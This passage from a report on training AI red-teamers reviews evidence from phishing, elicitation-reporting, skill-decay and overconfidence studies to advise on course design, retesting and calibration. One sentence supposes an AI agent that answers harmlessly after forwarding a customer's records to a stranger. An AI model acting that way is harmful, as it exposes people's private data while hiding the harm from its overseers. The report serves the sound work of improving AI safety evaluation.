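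The same mistake would be easy to make with red-teamers. If a company offers an optional course and its graduates find more flaws than other staff, this may be because the keenest people signed up. If a company instead sends its weakest evaluators on a course, the graduates may look worse than everyone else even though the course helped them.

Hydari and colleagues also compared the content of the training pages. When a page had none of the design features they studied, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the page dealt with emotions and mental shortcuts, and almost zero when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. These results make it plausible that content matters, but there were only 17 pages, and the ones about emotions always followed emails that appealed to curiosity, so the apparent benefit could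 partly be due to the kind of email.

A past click predicted the next one much better when the two emails used similar tricks. It was associated with an estimated increase in the chance of clicking again of 4.1 points when the emails shared no persuasive features and 11.1 points when they shared all of them. People's weaknesses seem to be fairly specific, so success against one kind of trick may be a poor guide to success against another.

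### Five weeks of practice and feedback

The most encouraging trial comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. *Employee risk recognition and reporting of malicious elicitations*, by Caputo, Danley and Ratcliff, tested a different kind of training from Caputo's earlier phishing trial, which had no significant result. The 72 MITRE employees in the study had to spot people who use what looks like professional networking to extract sensitive information, for example by flattering an engineer or pretending to know about a project already.

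All 72 employees read training slides, which MITRE's *Evaluating Skills-Based Training for Employee Risk Recognition and Reporting of Malicious Elicitations* (2025) describes as standard 30-minute computer training. The researchers randomly assigned half of the employees to practise as well. Over about five weeks, these 36 people received malicious and harmless practice messages during their normal work, and were supposed to report the malicious ones through MITRE's usual channels. After each round, they received individual feedback on what they had got right and wrong, with an explanation of the warning signs in each message.

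Both groups then believed the study had ended, but the researchers secretly sent them further messages for the next 12 months. The practice group reported 54.7% of the malicious messages and the slides-only group 31.0%, and the practice group was still ahead at the end of the year. MITRE's summary calls this a 25% improvement, but the difference is about 24 percentage points, which means the practice group reported about three-quarters more of the malicious messages than the slides-only group. The practice consisted of reading nine messages and deciding which to report.

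The practice group also raised more false alarms, reporting 18.2% of the harmless messages compared with 8.5%. Suppose that each group received 100 malicious and 100 harmless messages. On these rates, precision would be:

practice group: 55 / (55 + 18) ≈ 75%

slides only: 31 / (31 + 8.5) ≈ 78%

Detection rose a great deal and precision barely fell, but people may mostly have become readier to report messages rather than much better at telling malicious ones from harmless ones. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, the slides-only group could have reached 55% detection just by lowering its threshold for reporting, with false alarms on about 22% of harmless messages. The practice group's false-alarm rate was only slightly lower, at 18%. Caputo and colleagues calculate a clearer improvement in discrimination, but they first scale the detection and false-alarm rates by the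 shares of malicious and harmless messages, which is not the usual method. The test included only five harmless messages, too few to settle whether people became much better at telling the two kinds apart.

Even a greater willingness to report could be useful. People often notice something odd and say nothing, and a red-teamer who dismisses a strange output has missed a flaw, just like one who never produced it. The value of this willingness, however, depends on how much time the developer has to check the extra reports.

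The results also call for caution because the participants were volunteers, and recruitment had focused on people who networked actively or had public-facing jobs. The practice group spent more time on the subject and saw more examples, so the trial cannot separate the effect of practice and feedback from that of extra exposure. Caputo and colleagues suggest a better comparison, in which the control group would spend the same amount of time reading the same messages and feedback. All three researchers worked for MITRE, which has been seeking to license the training.

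Any of three differences could explain why this trial went so much better than the phishing trials. MITRE trained everyone in its practice group, whereas the hospital trained only people who had just made a mistake. MITRE's volunteers also knew they were practising and expected feedback, while the hospital's employees came across a training page in the middle of other work. Finally, MITRE told people when they had been right as well as when they had been wrong. A red-teaming course can have all three of these features.

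### How much applies to red-teamers

Phishing trials measure vigilance. A deceptive email arrives while employees are doing something else, and the right response is usually to leave it alone or report it. They can pass every test by doing nothing. Red-teamers, by contrast, volunteer or get paid to search for failures, and they have to create the situations in which those failures occur.

Because of this difference, phishing trials could understate how well red-teaming courses work. The hospital's training seems to have failed largely because people ignored it, and people who sign up for a two-day red-teaming course will presumably pay attention. A course lasting many hours can also include far more practice than a web page that most people close within ten seconds. A 1.7-point difference is therefore not enough to conclude that red-teaming courses are useless.

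But the difference could also make the trials too optimistic. Spotting a deceptive email means recognising a familiar pattern in a single message, while finding an unknown flaw in an AI system may require dozens of attempts, knowledge of the subject, and a sense of when to abandon an approach. MITRE's practice group improved at recognising warning signs that its members had seen on the slides. That skill is closest to the red-teamer's task of judging outputs against a written rule, so the result is some evidence that short training can teach that task, but almost none that it can or can't teach people to search for unknown flaws.

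The case for control groups, however, applies fully. At the hospital, the choice of email could change the click rate by almost 30 points, enough to hide any effect of training if the researchers had only compared one month with the next. Guo and colleagues' remote workers found that AI systems vary just as much. If a course tested people on that study's best-protected model at the start and its original model at the end, their success rate could rise fivefold even if they had learned nothing.

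### The missing trial

The most useful evidence would be a trial that randomly assigned people to a short AI red-teaming course or to no course, and then counted the flaws they found. A preliminary search for controlled trials of such courses found none, though it may have missed some, and AI companies may have run others privately. The exercises with students and clinicians described earlier can't show the effect of training, because all of their participants received the same introduction.

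Such a trial need not be large. Take the earlier example in which untrained people detect 30% of planted flaws and trained people 45%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, each group needs roughly

16 × (spread of individual scores / difference between groups)²

people, where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically differ from the average. In MITRE's trial it was about 24 percentage points. If red-teamers vary as much, each group would need 16 × (24 / 15)² ≈ 41 people. Anthropic's test of its safeguard attracted about 800 applicants, so recruiting that many should be possible.

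The trial would be more informative with a third group that spent as many hours as the trained group reading about and discussing past failures, without any practice. If both groups improved equally, organisers could use the cheaper reading course. All the groups should face the same systems for the same length of time, including at least one system unlike those in the course, because a course is of little use if it only improves performance on its own exercises.

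### What to look for in a course

Until someone runs that trial, the evidence favours courses with plenty of practice and individual feedback. MITRE's experiment supports this most directly, and the SQL injection study also supports it. In New York, 24 of the 25 staff said without prompting that they understood the method better after applying it themselves than after the class alone. That is only their opinion, but it agrees with the two experiments. There is much less evidence for courses made up of lectures and a quiz.

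Feedback takes more planning in red-teaming than in phishing training. Learners usually see at once when an attack works, but they don't see the flaws they missed, which are what beginners most need to hear about. An instructor can point these out if the practice system contains planted flaws. After each exercise, learners could see the full list, with an explanation of what might have led them to the ones they missed.

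Practice should also include harmless outputs. Nearly half of MITRE's practice messages were benign, and people got feedback when they reported one by mistake. A red-teaming course could do the same with borderline answers, some acceptable and some not. Otherwise learners may report anything unusual as a finding, and the developer will have to sort through those reports.

Exercises should also resemble the work trainees will do. Ryan and colleagues reviewed seven studies that recommended features for secure-coding courses, and all seven called for relevant material that trainees could use. These were mainly interview and observational studies, so they show what developers and security experts value rather than what improves performance. The New York training fits this advice. Its instructor spent four days beforehand watching the staff work, and the second hour was entirely about their own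 jobs. For a team that will test a customer service agent, practising on one seems better than practising on a general chatbot.

Even relevant exercises can prepare learners too narrowly if they are all alike. The SQL injection study found no clear benefit from practice when learners faced an unfamiliar problem, and the university employees' mistakes depended on the tricks in each email. A sensible compromise is to start with the kind of system learners will test, then vary the system, the type of harm and the likely attacker. Instructors can also ask learners to consider each category of threat in turn, since non-experts tend to concentrate on a few. This combination is only a reasonable guess, since none of the studies tested it.

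Courses should leave time for learners to improve their written findings. More than a third of the New York plans were too vague to use, and Stevens and colleagues suggest having coworkers question one another until the details are clear. In a red-teaming course, one learner could try to reproduce another's finding from the written report alone. A failed attempt would show both learners what the report was missing.

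Finally, people need time to take the course. Unread pages and missed sessions were common in these studies, and making a course compulsory is not enough. The hospital's compulsory annual security training made no detectable difference either, since people who had just completed it clicked about as often as people who were overdue. A manager who clears two days in everyone's diary and expects them to spend most of that time attacking practice systems will probably get more from the course than one who sends a link and a deadline.

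## Keeping the skill after the course

An evaluator who finishes a good course in January may be much less useful by December because of skill decay or content ageing. Skill decay is the loss of trained ability through time and disuse. The evaluator forgets which failures to look for, or gets out of the habit of trying a fourth approach after three have failed. Content ageing happens when AI systems change and the lessons no longer fit them, even if the evaluator remembers everything. Repeating the course can repair skill decay, but it does little about content ageing unless someone rewrites the course first.

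The evidence on decay comes from security training, mostly against phishing, rather than from red-teaming.

### What people remember after weeks or months

Anti-phishing training is usually thought to wear off within months, but the studies that Ho and colleagues cite are more encouraging. Reviewing this earlier work for their hospital trial, they write that after four to five months people do no better than before they were trained. The abstract of a talk by Luo, *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me*, says that employees typically forget the training after one to six months.

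The most informative of these studies, *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020), followed a German state surveying office that gave its staff a three-to-four-hour security tutorial. Separate groups of employees took a test before the tutorial, straight after it, or 4, 6, 8 or 12 months later. Each person judged 20 screenshots of emails, half of them phishing. The later groups hadn't taken the test before, so they couldn't do well just by remembering the screenshots.

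The researchers measured how well people could tell phishing emails from genuine ones, a score called sensitivity. A score of zero means they were guessing. Sensitivity doesn't rise if people just become more likely to call any email phishing, as participants in MITRE's trial may have.

| Time of test | People | Sensitivity | Share of gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutorial | 72 | 1.11 | – |
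| Straight after | 35 | 2.13 | 100% |
| 4 months | 34 | 1.60 | 48% |
| 6 months | 37 | 1.45 | 33% |
| 8 months | 54 | 1.39 | 27% |
| 12 months | 36 | 1.55 | 43% |

On these averages, staff kept about half of their gain at four months and a third at six. Reinheimer and colleagues conclude that the effect had worn off by six months, because the difference from the untrained group was no longer statistically significant. But the six-month group had only 37 people, so staff could have kept anywhere from none to about three-quarters of their gain. If every group had been twice as large, the same averages would probably have been significant at six months. The 12-month group, which had received no further training, did better than the groups at six and eight months, probably by chance, since people don't usually remember more as time passes.

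In *Phishing awareness and education*, Berens, Dimitrova and colleagues tested a similar course online with university students, who had to pass an exercise after each of its 12 chapters. The students spotted 63% of phishing emails before the course, 90% straight afterwards and 85% five months later. However, the results cover only 16 of the 46 people who started, and those 16 saw the same screenshots all three times.

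The students retained some skills better than others. When a link's web address differed from the real one by only a letter or two, detection rose from 46% to 71% and then fell to 42%. When the address had nothing to do with the supposed sender, detection rose from 66% to 100% and stayed there. With only 16 students, the exact figures mean little, but people may well lose the difficult distinctions first. A red-teamer who lost them would miss more of the subtle flaws but still find the obvious ones and get a respectable average score.

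*Knowledge Expiration in Security Awareness Training* (Zhang, 2018) gives the shortest estimate of how long the benefit lasts. Students at an American university took a 20-question security quiz, had a training session in class a week later, and immediately took the same quiz again. Average scores rose from about 12.5 to between 14.1 and 14.7, depending on the group. The groups then took a slightly different quiz after 15, 30 or 45 days and scored 12.9, 12.8 and 13.0, respectively. Zhang concludes that the benefit disappears within a month.

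These scores don't look much like gradual forgetting, since students who waited 45 days did as well as those who waited 15. Zhang suggests that the less motivated students had dropped out of the 45-day group, which had shrunk by about half. The change of questions may also have exaggerated the fall in scores, since students had already seen the questions on the quiz they took straight after training.

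Ho and colleagues' data on the hospital's annual training can't show how fast people forget. The training had no detectable effect, so employees may not have learned anything they could forget.

### A skill that seemed to last

In a more recent study, *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) taught people to tell AI-generated faces from photographs, a task closer to judging AI outputs. They recruited 524 adults online and assigned each to one of five image generators. Some participants watched a five-minute video covering all five generators and answered ten practice questions. The others watched a shorter video about only their assigned generator and answered five. Everyone saw an explanation after each practice question.

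Training improved accuracy in most conditions. Five months later, 342 people retook the test they had taken straight after training. The researchers compared scores for each of the 20 combinations of generator, type of training and test format, and found no significant decline in any of them. Average accuracy changed by between −7.3 and +6.4 percentage points.

This is encouraging, but people may have forgotten some of what they learned without showing a significant decline, just as people at the surveying office may have remembered some of it despite showing no significant gain. Each comparison involved only about 34 people answering ten questions. The largest drop in accuracy was from 76% to 69%. If the people who returned had started at 62%, the average for their whole group, they lost about half of what they had gained.

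Seeing the same images again may also have helped. People did about as well on 20 new images, but the researchers had not matched these for difficulty. More than a third of the participants had dropped out, and those who returned may have been keener. The study also had no untrained group, so nobody knows how much people would have improved just from taking the tests or from seeing more AI-generated faces in daily life.

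Practice may explain some of the variation between studies in how much people retained. At the surveying office, an instructor showed examples to a room of up to 40 people and asked one of them to justify each answer. The students and the people judging faces each answered practice questions, and they seem to have retained more. MITRE's practice group, which also received individual feedback, was still ahead of its control group after a year. In New York, most staff said after 30 days that they were still using what they had learned, but nobody tested them. The studies differ in too many other ways for this pattern to be more than suggestive.

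According to research that Zhang reviews, people forget procedures and mental tasks more readily than continuous physical skills such as riding a bicycle. Red-teaming is almost entirely mental and procedural work, so some loss of skill seems likely. The loss should be slowest for evaluators who test systems every week, because they practice on the job. Someone who takes a course and then tests a system twice a year is in much the same position as the surveying office's staff.

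### Training that never stops

Employers can also try to prevent decay by training people continuously. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group. During 2024, each employee received up to ten fake phishing emails. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short lesson before resuming normal work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

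The study had no untrained control group, so the training may not have caused the fall. The emails also varied in difficulty. 36% of recipients fell for one of them, and nobody fell for two others. The lowest monthly rate, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of people who fell for one email did not fall for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. But most people would not have repeated the mistake anyway. Suppose that every employee received ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of falling for each (the average for the year), and learned nothing. Then:

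fall for at least one: 1 − 0.949¹⁰ ≈ 41%

fall for exactly one: 10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹ ≈ 32%

So about 78% of those who fell for one email would never fall for another, even without any learning.

The newcomers' results are slightly better evidence. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but fell for about a quarter of the successful phishing emails, so they were at least three times as likely as other staff to be fooled. Less training could be one reason, but newcomers also don't yet know what a normal message from the personnel department looks like.

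Even if continuous training caused the whole improvement, the study would show only that people can keep a skill while training continues. It wouldn't show how long the skill lasts afterwards or how much training is enough. In another experiment by Zhang, students practised identifying phishing emails for five minutes once or twice a week for six weeks. About 10% of the trained students then fell for a fake email, compared with 20% of an untrained group, but the results for practising once and twice a week didn't differ significantly.

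### When the systems change

An evaluator who remembers everything from the course can still fall behind when newer systems make different errors. In the fake-face study, Guo, Jia and colleagues first catalogued the visible faults in 100 images from each generator. In images from three generators of an older type, more than half of the faces with glasses had frames that didn't match on the left and right. All three also produced badly formed teeth. The researchers found neither fault in the GPT-5 images, but more than half of the GPT-5 faces looked too perfect, a fault they had not seen in the older generators' images.

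Someone who had learned only about the older generators might carefully check the glasses and teeth in a GPT-5 image, find nothing wrong and conclude that it is a real photograph. A refresher on glasses and teeth would not make them more accurate and might make them more confident in the wrong answer.

Poorly matched lessons can make people less accurate. For the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, general training lowered people's accuracy at judging single images from 88% to 81%, while training on that generator specifically raised it from 89% to 97%. The general course was up to date, since it covered all five generators, but some people apparently applied its warning signs where they didn't belong and called more real photographs fake. Outdated warning signs could have the same effect.

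Newer systems are not always harder, since before any training people did better on faces from GPT-5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 than on faces from the two oldest generators. A course can become obsolete just because a new system fails in different ways from older ones.

A red-teaming course can become outdated when developers train models to resist the attacks it teaches. Attacks that break weak models often fail on stronger ones, so last year's examples may well fail on this year's models. Some of the model failures found in the medical workshop also did not recur a few months later, though this may partly be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently each time.

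A course can also become outdated when people start using a new kind of system. Someone trained to test chatbots learns to read answers for harmful content. But an AI agent might give a harmless answer after forwarding a customer's records to a stranger, so the evaluator also has to check what the agent did. Evaluators who remember everything from a chatbot course could still miss this because the course never covered it.

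The particular attacks taught in a course probably become outdated fastest, and rules for judging outputs change when a developer changes its policies. Habits such as asking who might misuse a system, changing one thing at a time and keeping good logs should remain useful through many new models. Guo, Jia and colleagues warn that any fixed list of faults will soon be out of date, and their videos teach a routine for inspecting an image as well as the faults themselves. A red-teaming course could likewise teach a general method and keep its examples separate, so that instructors can replace them without rewriting the rest.

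### How much refreshers could help

The value of refreshers depends on how quickly people forget. Assume, purely for illustration, that a course raises an evaluator's detection rate by 20 percentage points and that this gain halves every four months. After *t* months, the remaining gain is

20 × (1/2)^(*t*/4)

With one course a year, the gain falls to 10 points after four months, 5 after eight, and 2.5 just before the next course. The average over the year is much lower than with a refresher every four months that fully restores the skill:

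annual course: 20 × (1 − 1/8) / (3 × ln 2) ≈ 8 points

refresher every four months: 20 × (1 − 1/2) / ln 2 ≈ 14 points

Monthly refreshers would raise the average by 4 points, to about 18, but would require 12 sessions a year instead of three. An organisation that tests a system only twice a year could instead hold a refresher just before each project, so that its evaluators are near the full 20 points when it needs them.

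The assumed rate of decay matches the surveying office's results fairly well for the first eight months. At that rate, only 12.5% of the gain would remain after 12 months, but the office's staff seem to have kept about 43%. If forgetting does slow down over time, annual training is less wasteful than the example suggests.

Refreshers may also fail to restore the whole skill. Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave some employees a video or a set of interactive examples, each of which took most people less than ten minutes. Immediately afterwards, these employees' sensitivity was between 1.7 and 1.8, which represents about two-thirds of the tutorial's original gain. Employees who read a shorter text, which took about three minutes, reached only 1.56, compared with 1.45 for those who had no reminder. If each refresher in the example restored two-thirds of the original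 gain, the yearly average would be about 11 points instead of 14.

There is only weak evidence that the reminders had a lasting effect. Six months later, the video and interactive groups scored about 1.7, compared with 1.55 for people who had never received a reminder, a difference well within the margin of error. Reinheimer and colleagues compared the reminder groups with untrained staff, so their test doesn't show whether the reminders added anything to the original tutorial.

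Content ageing reduces the benefit further. Suppose an evaluator remembers half of the course, and only half of the course still applies to current systems. If these losses are independent, the gain is

20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 points

A refresher that repeats the old course would raise this to 10 points at most. To get back to 20, the organisation would also have to update the material.

### When to retest and retrain

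Retests can show whether graduates' skill has decayed or the course content has aged. Suppose a group of graduates finds 50% of the planted flaws in a practice system at the end of a course. If they find only 30% of a similar set of new flaws in the same system six months later, their skill has probably decayed. If they still find 50% there but only 30% in a current system, content ageing is more likely, although the current system may just be harder. If experienced evaluators who keep up with the field take both tests and also do much worse on the current system, its difficulty probably explains at least part of the graduates' drop.

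It is sensible to hold the first retest about four months after the course, since the surveying office's staff had lost roughly half of their gain by then. The test should use new flaws, because people may remember the old ones, and it should score obvious and subtle flaws separately. If the group has kept most of its gain, the organisation can wait longer before the next retest. If the gain has halved, evaluators need a refresher now and a shorter wait before the next retest. The organisation should base this decision on the group's results because, as with applicants' work samples, luck affects individual scores too much.

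The course should be checked after a major model update, even if the last retest was a week ago. An experienced evaluator can try the course's examples on the new version and replace those that no longer work. If the system has gained a new ability, such as browsing the web or sending email, evaluators should practise testing that ability before they start work on the new version. A minor update may need only a short note on what changed.

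A fixed schedule is still useful as a backstop. The surveying office decided to send its staff reminders every six months, and the same interval seems reasonable for evaluators who rarely test systems between projects. Zhang cites research suggesting that people can regain their best performance in less than half the original training time, so a refresher of less than a day might be enough after a two-day course. Most of that time should go to practice with current systems, especially on the subtle flaws evaluators missed in the retest.

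## Checking whether confidence matches ability

A retest measures how much skill an evaluator has kept. In a real evaluation, though, nobody has a list of the system's flaws, so the evaluator has to judge when to stop searching and how much confidence to express in the report. If a course raises people's confidence faster than their skill, they may stop too early and lead the developer to think the system is safer than it is.

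Overconfidence, as the term is used here, is a gap between two numbers:

overconfidence = estimated performance − measured performance

An evaluator who thinks they found 60% of the flaws in a test system, but found 45%, is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Self-efficacy, a person's rating of their ability to do a task, is different because it involves no measurement of performance. People whose detection rate has risen from 30% to 60% should rate themselves as more capable, and that confidence may help them keep trying after several failed attempts. A rise in self-efficacy is a problem only if skill hasn't kept up, and a confidence questionnaire can't show whether it has.

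### Ninety minutes in a simulated security centre

In *EduSOC*, Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had 50 students from three university courses play analysts in a security operations centre, the office that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. For about 90 minutes, small groups examined simulated alerts, searched the logs, questioned chatbots playing colleagues from other departments, and decided which alerts were genuine. Before and after the exercise, the students answered the same ten multiple-choice questions, which measured knowledge, and rated their own ability on a five-point scale, which measured self-efficacy.

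| Students | Number | Knowledge (out of 10) | Self-rated ability (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management undergraduates | 11 | 7.18 → 7.27 | 3.02 → 3.64 |
| IT and management undergraduates | 20 | 6.60 → 6.90 | 3.14 → 3.51 |
| Security postgraduates | 19 | 6.00 → 7.95 | 3.29 → 3.56 |

Self-ratings rose significantly in all three groups, but knowledge rose significantly only among the postgraduates. Confidence rose most among the management undergraduates, although they gained the least knowledge.

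The undergraduates may have been too modest at the start rather than overconfident at the end. The management students started with the highest knowledge scores and the lowest self-ratings. A self-rating of 3.64 out of 5 can't be subtracted from a knowledge score of 7.27 out of 10 to measure overconfidence. The students may also have improved at investigating alerts in ways that the ten multiple-choice questions didn't measure. Because there were only 11 management students, their true average gain in knowledge could be anywhere from about −1.0 to +1.2 points.

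The results show that confidence can rise in a class whose test scores barely move, so organisers shouldn't use one as a substitute for the other. Higgins and colleagues may already be able to get a better measure by checking how often confident verdicts were correct, since the software records students' confidence in each verdict and stores the right answer.

Confidence can be a poor guide to knowledge even without recent training. Adama, Biddle and colleagues (2026), in *Confident yet Concerned*, surveyed 236 computing students in New Zealand about online security and divided them into a more confident and a less confident group. The more confident group averaged 5.50 out of 7 on a knowledge test, only slightly above the other group's 5.25. There was no sign that students who knew less were more confident. The more confident group was also less interested in learning more.

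### How a little learning can raise confidence too far

The best-known experiments on beginners' confidence are in Sanchez and Dunning's *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018). In four of their six studies, people learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. Participants began cautiously, estimating that they were right 50% of the time when they were right about 55% of the time, according to Annie Duke's *BAD NEWS IN THE EVENT OF A ZOMBIE APOCALYPSE*. After a few cases, their confidence rose quickly and exceeded their accuracy.

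Sanchez and Dunning attribute this to the often mistaken theories that people formed from very few examples. When further cases challenged these theories, confidence levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved. Then confidence began to rise again. Participants had learned after every case whether they were right, as Dunning and a co-author explain in Hot Air's *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022). So telling people whether each answer was right may not be enough to prevent overconfidence.

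In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) randomly assigned 86 American students to three groups and asked them to diagnose hypothetical patients by choosing among four illnesses. One group had no preparation, another studied a sheet of illnesses and symptoms for five minutes beforehand, and an open-book group could consult the sheet throughout. On average, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 16 percentage points in the unprepared group, 33 in the five-minute group and 6 in the open-book group.

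The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger in the five-minute group than among the unprepared students because its members were about 8 points more confident and about 9 points less accurate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a gap mixes confidence with performance, which is a good reason for any course to report the two numbers separately.

The same students then diagnosed new patients, and this time they could ask for more symptoms before answering. After the first set of symptoms, the five-minute group asked for more 42% of the time, compared with 60% in each of the other groups. Accuracy no longer differed significantly between the groups, but the five-minute group was again the most overconfident. For red-teaming, the group's lower rate of asking is the most worrying result in the study, because declining to look at more symptoms is much like ending a search early. The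 open-book group had a reference sheet rather than more teaching, so the study doesn't show that longer training cures overconfidence.

People can gain confidence without learning anything useful. Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022), in *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, asked 198 people to imagine having to land a small plane after the pilot fell ill. Some first watched a silent video, less than four minutes long, that showed pilots landing a plane but not what their hands were doing. A retired airline pilot called it "100% useless". Those who watched it rated their confidence that they could land without dying at 37.8 out of 100, compared with 29.4 for the others. The estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 16 points. Even so, an instructor who demonstrates an attack should let learners try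 one themselves before asking how well they think they would do.

People who feel more confident after a course may even perform worse. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* describes a study of doctors who practised joint injections on simulators. Those who felt more confident afterwards tended to do worse with real patients. The correlation was weak (−0.25), accounting for only about 6% of the variation between doctors, but it does not support letting the most confident graduates work unsupervised.

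### Training people to spot liars

Judging whether a suspect is lying resembles one part of a red-teamer's job, deciding whether an ambiguous output is a failure. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006) combined results from 24,483 people and found that, without training, they correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Kassin and Fong's *I'm Innocent!* (1999) tested whether training helped people detect lies. Sixteen people either committed a mock crime, such as shoplifting, or did something similar but innocent, and then denied any crime under interrogation. Forty observers watched the recordings. Some had first studied material from the Reid Technique, an interrogation method that uses signs such as slouching and avoiding eye contact as evidence of lying. The trained observers were less accurate than the untrained ones, but they were more confident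 and gave more reasons for their judgements. A client could easily find reports from evaluators like these more convincing.

Kassin (2006), in *A critical appraisal of modern police interrogations*, adds that the training made observers more inclined to call suspects guilty and that several of the signs it taught don't predict lying. The observers were students who had received a shortened course, so he and a colleague later showed the recordings to police investigators. The investigators did no better than chance and were more confident than students. Those with more experience and special training were more inclined to judge people deceptive, but no more accurate.

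On average, this kind of training improves people's ability to detect lies. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies with control groups and found a small to medium improvement. They estimated that the average trained person would do better than about 63% of untrained people. Training helped people recognise lies but made almost no difference to how well they recognised truthful statements. Courses about what suspects say helped more than courses about how they look or sound. A later experiment by Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues, *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, fits this pattern. It gave 90 people training in fleeting facial expressions, a bogus course or no training, and the real training did not improve lie detection.

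A red-teaming course that taught unreliable warning signs could therefore make its graduates less accurate and more certain, and they would probably rate it highly in a satisfaction survey.

### The Dunning–Kruger effect and its critics

Overconfidence in beginners is often called the Dunning–Kruger effect, but that effect is a claim about people with low scores. In a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and David Dunning, the worst-performing quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed their test results at the 62nd, according to *Primus inter pares effect in high schools*. A popular graph instead plots confidence against growing competence, but the British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* points out that this graph is fictional.

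Critics argue that statistics alone could produce the Dunning–Kruger pattern, even if poor performers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. If everyone guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th percentile, would overestimate themselves by about 53 points. The top quarter, at about the 88th, would underestimate themselves by about 23.

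Luck can add to the pattern through regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Some people are in the bottom quarter only because they had a bad day, so an estimate based on their usual performance will look inflated. But according to *Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*, researchers have repeatedly shown that such explanations don't account for the whole effect. Motivation may also matter. *Prevalence of Dunning-Kruger effect in first semester medical students* cites evidence that poor performers overestimated themselves significantly less when rewarded for accuracy.

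This dispute hardly affects the experiment by Hong and colleagues, since random assignment spreads good and bad luck across the groups. It matters more to an organiser who calls a course's lowest scorers overconfident. Suppose an evaluator has a 40% chance of finding each of ten planted flaws and correctly expects to find four. By luck alone, they will find two or fewer about 17% of the time. An organiser would need results from several tests to distinguish this person from someone who is overconfident, though a group's average on one test can show whether the group as a whole is overconfident.

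### Short training that improved judgement

Brief training can also make people's judgements more accurate. In Kruger and Dunning's research, short training in logical reasoning helped people recognise the limits of their ability. Stronger evidence comes from a four-year forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people gave probabilities for world events. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with a control group.

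They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The same formula works for red-team findings. Take the evaluator from the first section who marked 12 findings as 90% certain when only six were real and distinct:

90% on every finding: (6 × 0.1² + 6 × 0.9²) / 12 = 0.41

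50% on every finding: (12 × 0.5²) / 12 = 0.25

The findings are the same in both cases, but the evaluator scores better by reporting the uncertainty honestly. An evaluator who could tell real findings from false ones would score better still. An improved Brier score can therefore come from better calibration, better separation of likely from unlikely events, or both.

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested a single session in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about common errors of judgement. The games reduced these errors by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced them by about 19% at both points. One of the errors was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, which could easily mislead an evaluator who already has a favoured theory about a system. The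 study did not measure overconfidence.

The results may differ because these courses taught people how to make judgements, while the five-minute sheet of symptoms taught facts about a subject. The studies also differ in many other ways. An organiser could reasonably set aside an hour of a two-day red-teaming course for practice in estimating probabilities. However, forecasters have a big advantage over red-teamers because they eventually find out what happened.

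### Why red-teaming invites overconfidence

Evaluators don't see the flaws they miss, so someone who has found four of ten flaws remembers four successes and has no sign that the other six exist.

Failed attempts don't correct this impression, because they may mean that the system is secure or that the evaluator tried the wrong thing. Someone who has just finished a course and tried everything it taught can easily conclude that the system is secure. If the course supplied a checklist, completing it also feels like finishing the job, even if the worst flaw wasn't on it.

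An evaluator who misses a flaw may never find out, even as their list of successes keeps growing. A user might discover the flaw months after release, when the evaluator has moved on to another project, and the developer may not pass on the news.

Medicine has a similar problem. *False certainty in the acquisition of anatomical and physiotherapeutic knowledge* notes that even experienced practitioners may not know whether their diagnoses were correct. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, participants at every stage of training were overconfident, and medical students were the worst calibrated. In 12.1% of the melanoma cases, participants missed the cancer and recommended doing nothing, the medical equivalent of a false clean result. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to correct overconfidence.

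People who spend a week being refused by a well-defended model may instead underestimate their ability. Red-teamers usually fail, as about 97% of attempts did in the prompt injection contest described earlier. Overconfidence seems more likely after a course with easy practice targets, where learners succeed often and nobody shows them what they missed. None of the studies above measured red-teamers' calibration, so organisers will have to measure it themselves.

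### When skill and overconfidence both rise

Suppose a trainee tests a practice system with ten planted flaws before a course and a similar system after it. Each time, the trainee knows there are ten flaws and estimates how many their reports have identified.

| | Flaws found | Trainee's estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 3 | 4 | 1 flaw (10 points) |
| After the course | 4 | 7 | 3 flaws (30 points) |

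The trainee became more skilled, finding one more flaw, but also less well calibrated, because the estimate rose by three. A confidence questionnaire would show a large gain and a skills test a modest one, but neither would show that the gap between confidence and skill had grown.

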